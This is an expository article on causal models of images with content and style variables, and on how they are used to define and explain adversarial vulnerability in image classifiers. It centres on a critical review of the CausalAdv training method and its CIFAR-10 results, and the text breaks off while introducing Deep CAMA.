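# Causal models of images with content and style, and how they define adversarial vulnerability

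## Images, their causes, and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label, such as "cow" or "dog". Most classifiers today are neural networks, trained by adjusting their parameters until their labels agree with those on a large collection of example pictures. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly. Szegedy and colleagues described the problem in 2013, and it remains unsolved.

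Several research groups have tried to explain adversarial vulnerability with causal models, which explicitly describe how an image is produced. In these models, hidden "content" variables determine what the image shows, and hidden "style" variables change only its appearance. Researchers can then define an attack, and a classifier that withstands it, in terms of the image's causes as well as its pixels.

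### Attacks within a perturbation budget

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three color values between 0 and 255. To attack a classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a cow on grass, an attacker adds a small positive or negative number to each color value. The perturbation budget limits the size of those numbers. A common choice is 8/255, which lets each value change by at most 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3% of its range. If δ is the list of changes, each expressed as a fraction of that range, the condition is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255, where ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest change.

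Changes of that size are hard to see, but their effects add up. Suppose a classifier's score for "cow" were a weighted sum of the 3,072 color values in a 32-by-32 picture, with each value scaled to between 0 and 1 and each weight either 0.01 or -0.01. Shifting every value by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the score would reduce it by about 0.96, which may well be enough to change the label. Neural networks are not weighted sums, but they often behave roughly like them over such short distances.

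To find the unfavorable direction, an attacker uses the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the true label. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2014, computes for each color value whether raising or lowering it increases the loss, and then moves every value by the full budget in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues turned into the standard method in 2017, takes several smaller steps:

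$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}), y)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, $y$ its true label, $f_\theta$ the classifier with parameters $\theta$, $L$ the loss and $\alpha$ the step size. The projection $\Pi$ moves any color value outside the budget back to the budget's edge.

A single attack can fail for technical reasons and make a weak classifier look strong. In 2020, Croce and Hein therefore assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four: two versions of PGD with different loss functions; FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label; and Square Attack, which tries random changes to square patches of the image without using gradients.

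The most successful defense is adversarial training, in which the trainer attacks the training pictures and teaches the classifier to label the attacked versions correctly. Formally, the trainer looks for the parameters that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

so that the inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum the trainer's. The history, as Wu, Song and colleagues recount in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, runs from training on FGSM pictures to training on PGD pictures and, more recently, to adding large numbers of synthetic training pictures. It is an expensive procedure. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the cost of a training step with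 the usual ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary one.

Researchers usually measure progress on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 color photographs in ten classes such as "horse" and "ship". The highest robust accuracy there at a budget of 8/255 is 75.28%, a figure that Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) takes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on its entries. The network that achieved it, MeanSparse by Amini and colleagues, scores 93.6% on unaltered test pictures, about six points below the best ordinary classifier's 99.5%. AutoAttack still turns roughly 18 of every 100 test pictures from right to wrong. The record has moved slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues reported 74% in 2024, and Wu and colleagues reached 74.97% with a different kind of network. The record covers only defenses that use neither randomness nor an optimization loop at test time. RobustBench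 excludes the others because attackers who adapt to them have frequently broken them, as Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) explain in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*.

Some of the gap between robust accuracy and 100% may come from the benchmark itself. Bartoldson and colleagues asked people to label attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that their best network had got wrong, and estimated from the answers that human accuracy under AutoAttack would also level off near 90%. They judged that in about one attacked picture in ten, the perturbation had changed the image so much that the original label no longer fit. One of their examples is a horse that people stopped calling a horse. The study used few people, and the attack targeted a network already trained for robustness, which earlier work had found to produce pictures that mislead people more easily. Even so, the estimate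 matters for any definition of an attack, because a limit on pixel changes is supposed to guarantee that the true label stays the same, and at 8/255 on pictures this small it apparently does not always do so.

### Features that predict the label and break easily

Ilyas and colleagues gave an influential explanation in 2019 of why such small changes can fool a classifier. They used "feature" for any quantity computed from a picture, such as the amount of green in it, the outline of a leg, or a faint texture that no person would notice. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and a useful feature is also robust if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget. They claimed that ordinary photographs contain many useful features that are not robust, and that training only for accuracy does not discourage a classifier from using them.

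Their best-known experiment tested this directly. They perturbed each photograph, within a small limit, until an existing classifier returned a randomly chosen label, then put it into a new training set under that label. The photograph of the cow, for example, was perturbed until the classifier returned "dog" and was then labeled "dog". To a person, the new set looks full of labeling mistakes. Yet a fresh classifier trained only on this set performed well on ordinary photographs with their correct labels. Because the training labels were unrelated to the objects visible in the pictures, the classifier can only have learned from the perturbations. The perturbations toward "dog" therefore contained patterns that also accompany dogs in ordinary photographs.

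This finding is evidence against the view that adversarial perturbations are meaningless noise that happens to fool one particular network, but it does not show what the fragile patterns are. *CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) interprets the experiment as evidence that classifiers fit a statistical association between label and style while dropping the genuine content. The experiment established that the patterns are predictive and easy to perturb, but it did not trace them to any cause. Deciding whether a pattern belongs to an image's content or its style requires an account of what produces images.

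### A causal model of a photograph

A structural causal model is a set of equations, each of which computes one variable from its direct causes and an independent noise term. Three variables are enough for the photograph. The content $C$ is the animal, cow or dog. The style $S$ is the ground it stands on, grass or beach. The image $X$ is the grid of color values.

$$C := U_C \qquad S := U_S \qquad X := g(C, S, U_X)$$

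The sign := means that the right-hand side causes the left-hand side, so changing the image does not change the cow. The noise terms $U_C$, $U_S$ and $U_X$ represent everything else, such as which animal walked past and how the photographer held the camera. The function $g$ is the whole physical process of taking the picture. We can also draw the model as the graph C → X ← S, where each arrow points from a cause to its effect. We also assume that the label depends only on the animal, so a cow is labeled "cow" wherever it stands.

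We can use these equations to define exactly what it means to change a variable. A hard intervention sets a variable to a fixed value and cuts it off from its causes. Under do(S = beach), a constant replaces the equation for $S$, and every animal stands on sand. A soft intervention replaces the equation with another one, so the variable can still vary. For example, a farmer who starts driving the herd to the shore one day in three makes a soft intervention on $S$.

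Both kinds of intervention describe what would happen to photographs in general, whereas a counterfactual describes how one particular photograph would have looked if, for example, this cow had stood on the beach at this moment. To calculate it, one infers the noise terms from the actual picture, such as the cow's pose and the tilt of the camera, replaces the equation for $S$ with the constant "beach", and runs the equations again with the same noise. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, write the image that results from a style intervention δ as X(Δ = δ), which makes it convenient to compare a classifier's output on the same object under two styles. In practice nobody has the true $g$ for photographs, so a researcher must either photograph the same cow twice or train a generative model to approximate $g$, in which case the counterfactual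 is only as accurate as the model.

So far the animal and the ground have varied independently, but in real photograph collections cows mostly stand on grass. A common cause of two variables, called a confounder, can produce such a pattern even though neither variable influences the other. Here the confounder is the place where the photograph was taken. Suppose half the pictures come from a farm, where nine animals in ten are cows and nine pictures in ten show grass. The other half come from a seaside resort, where one animal in ten is a cow, the others are dogs, and one picture in ten shows grass. Animal and ground are independent within each place, but over the whole collection 82% of the animals on grass are cows (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41, out of the 0.5 of pictures that show grass), against 18% of the animals on sand.

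A classifier that ignores the animal and predicts "cow" for grass and "dog" for sand is therefore right 82% of the time on this collection. Under do(S = beach) it predicts "dog" for every image and is right half the time, because half the animals are still dogs. A soft intervention can lower accuracy further. If the farm keeps its animals on sand nine times in ten and the resort keeps its animals on grass equally often, the classifier is right only 18% of the time. Neither intervention changes any animal's label. The link between grass and "cow" is a spurious correlation, which here means a statistical association between style and label that does not come from style causing the label.

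Real classifiers make the same mistake. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen describe systems that predicted a person's gender from a photograph of the iris. Their accuracy had looked good but dropped when the test set contained only eyes without cosmetics. The classifiers had largely learned to detect mascara, which thickens and darkens the eyelashes. Some lashes stay in the picture after the software cuts out the iris.

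Style and content can also become correlated without a common cause, through a common effect, called a collider. In the graph C → X ← S, the image itself is a collider. Suppose, in the version without the farm and the resort, that separate fair coin tosses determine the animal and the ground. All cows are brown, all dogs are black, and the picture is a thumbnail so small that a viewer can tell only whether it contains any brown. Sand is also brown, so brown appears in three of the four equally likely combinations: cow on grass, cow on sand and dog on sand. If the thumbnail contains brown and the ground is grass, the animal must be a cow. If the ground is sand, a cow and a dog are equally likely. The ground therefore carries information about the animal once the picture is known, although it carried none before. This happens because the thumbnail preserves so little. In a sharp photograph,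 the animal's outline identifies it and the ground adds no information.

### Which changes leave the label alone

The perturbation budget sorts changes to a picture by size, which is easy to check but doesn't reliably match whether a person would still recognize the same object. Moving the cow from the meadow to the beach changes most of the color values by far more than 8/255, so robust accuracy measured at that budget gives no guarantee about the beach picture, even though a person would still see a cow. And if the estimate by Bartoldson and colleagues is right, some changes well inside the budget do alter what a person sees.

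A causal model classifies changes to an image by their cause. If the label depends only on content, an intervention on style does not change the label, however much it changes the pixels. This gives a reason for counting a change as harmless, beyond a threshold on its size. It also suggests that a robust classifier should give the same answer for all images that differ only in style. However, image datasets contain only pixels and labels, so the researcher has to specify what counts as content and style.

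The researcher decides which features of an image are content and which are style, because the physics of a photograph doesn't determine the split. For someone sorting holiday pictures from farm pictures, the ground is content and the animal hardly matters. Coat color is style for a classifier that separates cows from dogs, but content for one that separates breeds of cattle. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen raise the same difficulty in a footnote, asking whether gray is an integral part of being an elephant or whether a colored elephant would still count as one. They answer that the division can change with the circumstances. A theorem about robustness to style therefore covers only changes in the features that the modeler has chosen to call style.

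The three-variable model also does not yet include the attacker. An adversarial perturbation, a pattern of tiny adjustments computed from the parameters of one particular network, is not a feature of the scene like a beach or a kind of lighting, and no camera would produce it. Published models place it at different points in the causal graph. Zhang and colleagues give the perturbation its own variable, which is added to the finished image and has the classifier's parameters among its causes.

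## CausalAdv: an adversarial distribution defined by intervening on the perturbation

*Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Causality*, which Zhang and colleagues first posted in June 2021 and published in 2022 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, gives the perturbation its own variable in a causal graph. This lets Zhang and colleagues define an attack as an intervention on that variable. They also use the graph to explain why classifiers are vulnerable, and they base a training method, CausalAdv, on that explanation. The graph supports the definition of an attack much better than it supports the explanation, and the method's gains in accuracy do little to settle whether the explanation is right.

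### The graph and the attack

The graph has seven variables. Content $C$ and style $S$ are independent of each other, and both cause the natural image $X$. Content alone causes the label $Y$. The perturbation $E$ has three causes: the image, the label and the classifier's parameters $\theta$. The classifier receives the perturbed image $\tilde X$. With a noise term $U$ for each mechanism, the equations are

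$$X := g(C, S, U_X) \qquad Y := a(C, U_Y) \qquad E := M(X, Y, \theta, U_E) \qquad \tilde X := X + E$$

The noise $U_E$ represents everything else that affects the perturbation, such as the random starting point that many PGD attacks use. Algorithms can infer causal graphs from data, but they struggle with objects as large as images, so Zhang and colleagues built their graph from general knowledge of how images and attacks are produced.

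The mechanism $M$ is the only part that changes between a peaceful world and an attacked one. The hard intervention do(E = 0) removes the perturbation, so $\tilde X$ equals $X$ and the images and labels follow the natural distribution $P(X, Y)$. An attacker makes a soft intervention, replacing $M$ with a mechanism that searches for the most damaging perturbation:

$$E_{adv} = \arg\max_{E' \in B} L(f_\theta(X + E'), Y)$$

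Here $B$ is the set of permitted perturbations, for example all those that change no color value by more than 8/255. The joint distribution of images and labels under this mechanism is the adversarial distribution, $P_\theta(\tilde X, Y)$. It has the subscript $\theta$ because the attacker computes the perturbation for one particular classifier.

As an example of the definition, suppose a picture consists of only two numbers, outline and texture. The outline is 0.90 for every cow and 0.10 for every dog. The texture, which measures a faint pattern in the coat, is 0.51 for every cow and 0.49 for every dog. The attacker may shift each number by at most 0.03. Classifier A answers "cow" when the outline exceeds 0.5, and classifier B answers "cow" when the texture exceeds 0.5.

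| Mechanism for E | Cow picture (outline, texture) | Dog picture (outline, texture) | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do(E = 0) | 0.90, 0.51 | 0.10, 0.49 | 100% | 100% |
| Attack on A | 0.87, 0.51 | 0.13, 0.49 | 100% | 100% |
| Attack on B | 0.90, 0.48 | 0.10, 0.52 | 100% | 0% |

The attack on B reverses the relation between texture and label. In natural pictures a texture above 0.5 always accompanies a cow, but in B's adversarial distribution it always accompanies a dog. The attacker needs to know the label, because it must lower the texture of cows and raise that of dogs. The table also shows why the trainer cannot collect attacked pictures only once. If the trainer refits B to them, B learns to answer "cow" for low textures. The attacker then computes new perturbations against the refitted B, so the pictures B was refitted to no longer represent the attack. Adversarial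 training therefore recomputes the attack at every step.

Zhang and colleagues obtain weaker attackers by deleting arrows into $E$. Deleting the arrow from $\theta$ gives a black-box attack, in which the attacker knows the image and its label but not the classifier's parameters. Deleting the arrow from $X$ gives a universal attack, in which the same perturbation has to work on every image. Deleting the arrows from both $Y$ and $\theta$ makes the perturbation a transformation of the image alone, which researchers have used to test how sensitive a network is to small changes.

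Many black-box attacks, including AutoAttack's Square Attack, send images to the classifier and use its outputs to choose the perturbation. Those outputs depend on $\theta$, so the arrow from $\theta$ to the perturbation should stay. The graph without that arrow fits only an attacker who never queries the target, for instance one who computes the perturbation on a different network and hopes that it transfers.

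No arrow runs from $E$ or $\tilde X$ to $Y$, so an attacked picture keeps its label by definition, whatever the set $B$ contains. If $B$ allowed arbitrary changes, an attacker could paint a dog over the cow and the label would still be "cow". Only the perturbation budget prevents this, and it comes from outside the causal model. If Bartoldson and colleagues are right, the budget does not always prevent it. CausalAdv defines an attack by its cause but, like earlier work, uses the size of the pixel changes to separate harmless attacks from harmful ones.

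### The claim about where vulnerability comes from

The argument begins at the collider. Style and label are independent over a whole collection of pictures. For a given image, however, the path S → X ← C → Y is open, so the style can carry information about the label. Zhang and colleagues then split the label's distribution by style:

$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_s P(s\mid X)\,P(Y\mid X,s) \qquad P_\theta(Y\mid \tilde X)=\sum_s P_\theta(s\mid \tilde X)\,P_\theta(Y\mid \tilde X,s)$$

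The factor $P(s \mid X)$ is the probability that image $X$ has style $s$, and $P(Y \mid X, s)$ is the distribution of the label given that image and style. An attack could alter either factor. Altering the distribution of styles would visibly change textures or lighting, which a perturbation too small to see hardly does. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack must work through $P(Y \mid X, s)$, the association between label and style at a given image. On their account, classifiers are vulnerable because they fit this association too closely and neglect the content.

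The expansion does not support that conclusion, because it holds for any variable. If we replaced the style $s$ with the weekday on which the picture was taken, the label's distribution would still be a sum over weekdays, and the attack would still leave the weekday unchanged. The same reasoning would then imply, absurdly, that the attack must work through the association between label and weekday. Style differs from the weekday only because there is an open path between style and label, which permits an association but does not guarantee one. If an image reveals its content exactly, as a sharp photograph of a cow does, then $P(Y \mid X, s)$ equals $P(Y \mid X)$, so the style adds no information about the label beyond what the image provides.

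The two-number pictures are a more direct counterexample because they contain no style. Outline and texture both depend on the animal, so both are effects of content. Classifier B still fails on every attacked picture, because cows and dogs differ in texture by only 0.02 and the attacker may shift it by 0.03. The association that the attack reverses arises along Y → E → X̃, because the attacker uses the label. Under this graph, a classifier can therefore be completely vulnerable without any spurious correlation. Experiments are needed to determine whether real classifiers fail because of style.

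The claim is also hard to reconcile with the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues cite to support it. That experiment found fragile features that predict the label over a whole test set. In the CausalAdv graph, style is independent of content and content alone causes the label, so even a fragile feature must depend at least partly on content to predict the label.

Dropping the independence assumption would remove this contradiction, and an experiment on photographs gives some reason to drop it. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 images from each class of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and removed the backgrounds with a segmentation program. Accuracy fell for many classes, but it fell only slightly or rose for others. Removing a background makes a picture unnatural,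 which may itself lower accuracy, but that would not explain the gains. A simpler explanation is that some backgrounds help identify a class and others mislead the classifier, as grass did in the collection of farm and seaside pictures. A style variable independent of content cannot represent a background that reliably accompanies a class.

### In what sense the perturbation is a change of style

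In the graph, the attacker replaces the mechanism for $E$ and leaves the style $S$ unchanged, along with the natural image $X$ and everything that produced it, such as the ground and the lighting. Yet Zhang and colleagues begin by assuming that natural and adversarial examples differ in "nuisance factors", their term for causes that do not bear on the label, and they define style as exactly those factors. They reason that if an attack changed anything relevant to the task, people would change their answers too, and people usually don't.

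Defining style more widely, as every cause of the perturbed image that does not affect the label, would include the perturbation $E$ but make style depend on content. The attacker computes $E$ from the image and the label, and content causes both, so the pair $(S, E)$ would not be independent of content. The independence assumption would then fail under attack, which is the situation the model is meant to describe.

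Alternatively, the attack might imitate a change of style. For some other style $s'$, the image $g(C, s', U_X)$ might equal $X + E$, so that nobody could tell the perturbed picture from a natural one taken under different conditions. Whether this can happen depends on which pictures $g$ can produce. It seems unlikely for real photographs, because changes in lighting or ground don't produce a pattern computed from one network's parameters.

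The remaining interpretation is that the classifier's internal representation may contain numbers that track style, and that a perturbation may shift those numbers even though the style itself has not changed. The training method relies on this. The hypothesis is reasonable, but "style" now refers to part of a network, and nothing in the graph ensures that this part corresponds to the ground or the lighting.

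### From two distributions to a training loss

If the adversarial distribution matched the natural one, an attacker would gain nothing from attacking. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for parameters that bring the two together, both overall and for each style:

$$\min_\theta\; d\big(P(Y\mid X),\,P_\theta(Y\mid\tilde X)\big)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_s\, d\big(P(Y\mid X,s),\,P_\theta(Y\mid\tilde X,s)\big)$$

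Here $d$ is a distance between two distributions over labels, $\mathbb{E}_s$ is an average over styles, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the comparison within each style.

Nobody can write down the adversarial distribution explicitly, so CausalAdv replaces each distance with something a computer can minimize. It takes $d$ to be the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the natural and adversarial distributions is at most the sum of their distances from the classifier's output probabilities. Fitting the classifier to both natural and attacked pictures can make both of these distances small.

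The inequality compares the distributions at the same pixel values, which makes sense only if attacked and natural pictures cover the same set of possible images. Zhang and colleagues assume they do because perturbations are bounded, but a bound does not guarantee it. In the two-number example, every attacked cow has a texture of 0.48, which no natural picture has.

Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance by the square root of half the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of how far one distribution lies from another. They drop the square root. The divergence reduces to the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, if one ignores a term for how ambiguous the labels themselves are. They treat the comparison within each style in the same way, with a second classifier $k$ that predicts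 the label from an estimate $\hat s$ of the style. The result is

$$\min_{\theta,\,k}\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\Big[L(f_\theta(X+E_{adv}),Y)+\gamma L(f_\theta(X),Y)+\lambda\big(L(k(\hat s(X+E_{adv})),Y)+\beta L(k(\hat s(X)),Y)\big)\Big]$$

When $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are both zero, only the loss on attacked pictures remains, which is the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues. Keeping the loss on natural pictures, setting $\lambda$ to zero, and replacing the label in the loss on attacked pictures with the classifier's own prediction for the natural picture gives TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a classifier's predictions on a picture and its attacked copy. CausalAdv has two versions. CausalAdv-M adds the style terms to Madry's method, and CausalAdv-T adds them to TRADES, so comparing each version with the method it extends isolates the effect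 of the style terms.

It is odd, though, that those terms reward $k$ for predicting the label from the style, since a defense against a spurious correlation would more naturally discourage this. CausalAdv keeps the correlation and tries to make it the same with and without an attack. The main classifier benefits only because it shares its internal representation with $k$. Debbi (2024), in *CausAdv*, a similarly named paper on detecting adversarial examples, also objects that the method leaves the spurious correlations in place. Zhang and colleagues leave eliminating them to future work.

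### How the method estimates style

Training pictures come with labels but not with any record of their style, so the method needs a stand-in. The network first turns an image into a list of numbers, its representation $r(X)$, and the output layer multiplies that list by a matrix $W_c$ to get one score per class. Zhang and colleagues take these scores as the estimate of the content. For the style they multiply the same list by another matrix, $W_s$, and add random noise $n$:

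$$\hat c(X) = W_c\, r(X) \qquad \hat s(X) = W_s\, r(X) + \sigma n \qquad n \sim \mathcal N(0, I)$$

The noise represents the many styles that an image might have, and the assumption that it is Gaussian spares them from going through those styles one at a time. For a linear $k$, they prove that the average loss over all the noise is no larger than the loss from the following probability, where $\mu = W_s r(X)$ is the style estimate without noise and $w_i$ is the list of weights that $k$ uses for class $i$:

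$$P(Y=i)=\frac{e^{\,w_i^\top\mu}}{\sum_j e^{\,w_j^\top\mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\|w_j-w_i\|^2}}$$

The proof uses only the fact that the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, and a simple formula for the average of an exponential of a Gaussian variable. In effect, each rival class $j$ gets a bonus added to its score, which grows with the noise and with the difference between the two classes' weights. Suppose the correct class scores 2, its only rival scores 1, $\sigma$ is 1 and the two classes' weight vectors are a distance of 1 apart. The rival's bonus is then 0.5, which lowers the correct class's probability from 0.73 to 0.62. Training must therefore push the correct class further ahead than an ordinary loss would require.

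Content and style are independent in the graph, so Zhang and colleagues want their estimates to be independent too. They choose $W_s$ so that the style estimate has zero covariance with every class score. Zero covariance implies independence if the representation follows a Gaussian distribution, which they assume. This assumption is doubtful for a trained classifier, because its representations tend to form a separate cluster for each class.

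This procedure counts as style whatever the output layer does not currently use. The main experiments use ResNet-18, an 18-layer network whose representation has 512 numbers, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes. Up to 502 independent combinations of those numbers are therefore uncorrelated with the class scores, and all of them can count as style. If the classifier does not use a cow's legs, the legs count as style until training changes the output layer.

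This creates a dilemma for the style terms. In the graph, style alone carries no information about the label, so with a perfect style estimate $k$ could do no better than guess. If $k$ does predict the label, the estimate must contain some content. The accuracy of $k$ would show which is the case, but the paper's tables give accuracies only for the main classifier.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and a wider, 34-layer network, WRN-34-10, on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They tested both networks with 20-step PGD (PGD-20) and the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W), which directly targets the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. They also tested WRN-34-10 with AutoAttack. The table gives accuracy in percent.

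| Network and test | Madry training | CausalAdv-M | TRADES | CausalAdv-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no attack | 83.56 | 80.42 | 81.39 | 81.22 |
| ResNet-18, PGD-20 | 51.92 | 54.44 | 53.64 | 54.55 |
| ResNet-18, C&W, 20 steps | 51.00 | 52.51 | 51.39 | 52.95 |
| ResNet-18, PGD-20, end of training | 46.38 | 51.82 | 52.80 | 53.64 |
| WRN-34-10, AutoAttack | 49.58 | 51.56 | 52.46 | 54.09 |

All but one of the ResNet-18 rows are for the best network saved during training. The results were good by 2022 standards: the 54.09% accuracy under AutoAttack was slightly higher than the 53.74% of a strong method of the time, though it is far below the current record.

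CausalAdv-M gains 2.5 points under PGD-20 and loses 3.1 points on natural images. TRADES, which has no style term, makes a similar trade-off from the same baseline, gaining 1.7 points and losing 2.2. CausalAdv-T is more informative because it improves on TRADES by 0.9 points and loses only 0.2 on natural images. Both variants also gain under AutoAttack, by 2.0 and 1.6 points. Repeated ResNet-18 runs varied by only a few tenths of a point, so these gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

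The largest difference appears at the end of training. Adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test images while it keeps rising on training images. From the best network to the last, robust accuracy on test images drops 5.5 points with Madry training, 2.6 with CausalAdv-M, and less than one with TRADES. TRADES has no style term, so a method doesn't need one to resist robust overfitting.

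The headline figure of 54.44% depends on several choices. It uses a neural network for $k$, although the bound on the loss holds for a linear $k$, which gives 53.36%. Keeping the square roots from Pinsker's inequality gives 52.98%. Zhang and colleagues also tried five values of $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 2, with results from 53.16% to 54.44%. All these versions beat Madry training, so the gain is real in their setup, but it is closer to 1 to 2 points than 2.5.

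Zhang and colleagues also tested for false robustness. A defense can appear strong because it leaves the attacker with useless gradients, and one sign of this is that stronger attacks work no better than weak ones. Raising PGD from 20 steps to 100 lowered the accuracy of the final CausalAdv-M network from 51.82% to 48.05%, which they rightly count as evidence against this problem. When they let the attacker maximize the complete CausalAdv loss, accuracy hardly changed, at 51.68%. The drop to 48.05% also means that the 20-step test overstated the network's robustness by almost four points. The paper has no 100-step figure for Madry training for comparison, so the AutoAttack figures are the safer guide to the size of the gain.

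CausalAdv also improves accuracy under attack on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD-20 rises from 25.15% to 27.62%. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it rises from 95.75% to 96.37% under a 40-step attack with a much larger perturbation budget. Debbi writes that the method was evaluated only on CIFAR, which overlooks the MNIST results. He is right that it was not tested on larger datasets such as ImageNet. His explanation, that a causal graph scales poorly to high-dimensional data, is less convincing, because the graph has seven variables whatever the size of the image and the training method adds only a small second classifier to ordinary adversarial training.

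### What the gains can show about the cause

The experiments show that the style terms help, but they don't isolate whether the terms help by correcting a reliance on style, which is what would support the causal claim. The style terms amount to a second classifier, also trained on attacked pictures, that uses parts of the representation the main classifier does not. This might improve robustness just by spreading information about the label more widely through the network. A control could settle this, for example a second classifier attached to a random part of the representation that is not assumed to represent style. The published ablations switch loss terms on and off but include no such control.

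Zhang and colleagues report one analysis meant to test the mechanism. For each test picture, they measured how far the attack shifted the predicted label distribution, given the style, and sorted the pictures into ten groups by the size of the shift. CausalAdv-M beat Madry training most clearly on the pictures with the largest shifts, and they take this as evidence that the method works where natural and adversarial distributions differ most. But any defense handles most of the pictures whose predictions barely move under attack, so nearly every improvement would show up in the groups with large shifts.

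Other causal accounts of vulnerability have led to gains of similar size. *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (2023) uses instrumental variables, which influence an outcome only through the cause under study. It reports that adding its method to adversarial training of a ResNet on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 43.0% to 46.2%, with no loss on natural images. In *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (2021), Tang, Tao and Zhang trace vulnerability to a confounder, and Debbi credits their method with better robustness on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues call that confounding assumption strong and describe their own premises as more general. If defenses derived from different graphs all gain a few points, we cannot tell from the gains which graph is right.

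Baseline scores vary between papers. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) reports AutoAttack accuracies of 46.26% and 51.75% for reruns of Madry training and TRADES on WRN-34-10, while Zhang and colleagues report 49.58% and 52.46%. The 3.3-point difference for Madry training is larger than the 2.0 points that CausalAdv-M adds. This doesn't undermine Zhang and colleagues' comparison, in which all four methods share a training setup, but it does mean that ordinary training details can matter as much as the causal term.

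Every version of CausalAdv also keeps the loss on attacked pictures, so the experiments don't show what causal reasoning achieves without adversarial training. A related method, from *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022), targets spurious correlations and uses no attacked pictures in training. It performed very well on MNIST but did worse than adversarial training on CIFAR-10. If style correlations were the main source of vulnerability, a method that reduces them should do better on its own, though this method may be bad at reducing them.

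### An independent re-evaluation

Ness, Marijan and Bose (2023), in *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness*, retrained CausalAdv and three other causal methods, all but one with ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, their CausalAdv network scored 80.5% on natural pictures, almost exactly the original figure, and averaged 45.4% over seven attacks, the highest average of the four methods. This average is not comparable with 54.44%, because four of the seven attacks limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation and because Ness et al. selected the network by its accuracy on natural pictures. They did not train a plain Madry baseline or run AutoAttack. Their study therefore confirms that CausalAdv produces a fairly robust classifier, but leaves open whether the style terms are responsible.

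Their measurements of the style estimate itself are more revealing. They trained a decoder to reconstruct the picture from this estimate alone, before noise was added, and compared its error with that of a decoder given a constant input. On CIFAR-10, the style estimate reduced the reconstruction error by only about 1.5%, while the content estimate reduced it by roughly 18%. A measure of statistical dependence that runs from 0 to 1 was 0.09 between picture and style and 0.42 between picture and content. An estimate that captured the ground, the lighting and the pose should do far better, since those determine most of the pixel values. The part of the network that CausalAdv treats as style seems to contain very little information about the picture.

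Ness and colleagues regard this more favorably. Across the four methods and three datasets, the networks whose content and style estimates were less dependent on each other also lost less accuracy under attack, with a correlation of 0.82, and they call this strong evidence that separating the two helps. But an almost empty style estimate is independent of everything, so CausalAdv would score well on separation even if it had separated nothing. CaaM had the least separation and lost the most accuracy under attack, but it was designed for recognizing objects in rare contexts and does not train on attacked pictures. CAMA had the most separation, but its accuracy on natural CIFAR-10 pictures was only 35.1%, so it could not fall far under attack. With only twelve data points and such large differences between the methods, the correlation is weak evidence that separating style from content made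 any of the networks robust.

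## Deep CAMA: attacks as interventions on causes that can be manipulated

In CausalAdv, the attacker perturbs a finished image. In the earlier paper *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020) instead define an attack as an intervention on the causes of the image that an adversary can manipulate. They use this definition to build a classifier called the deep causal manipulation augmented model, or deep CAMA. The definition suits shifted or rotated images well, but they acknowledge that it fits FGSM and PGD poorly, even though they tested their classifier against both.

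### Which interventions count as an attack

Deep CAMA divides the causes of an image $X$ into the label $Y$, the causes $M$ that someone can change artificially, and all other causes $Z$. For a handwritten digit, $Y$ is the digit, $Z$ is the handwriting style, and $M$ might be a rotation or shift of the picture.

$$X := g(Y, Z, M, U_X)$$

In Deep CAMA the label causes the image, whereas in CausalAdv content causes both the label and the image. A later section discusses the consequences of this difference. Neither $Z$ nor $M$ affects the label, so both would count as style. They differ only in that an adversary can manipulate $M$ but not $Z$.

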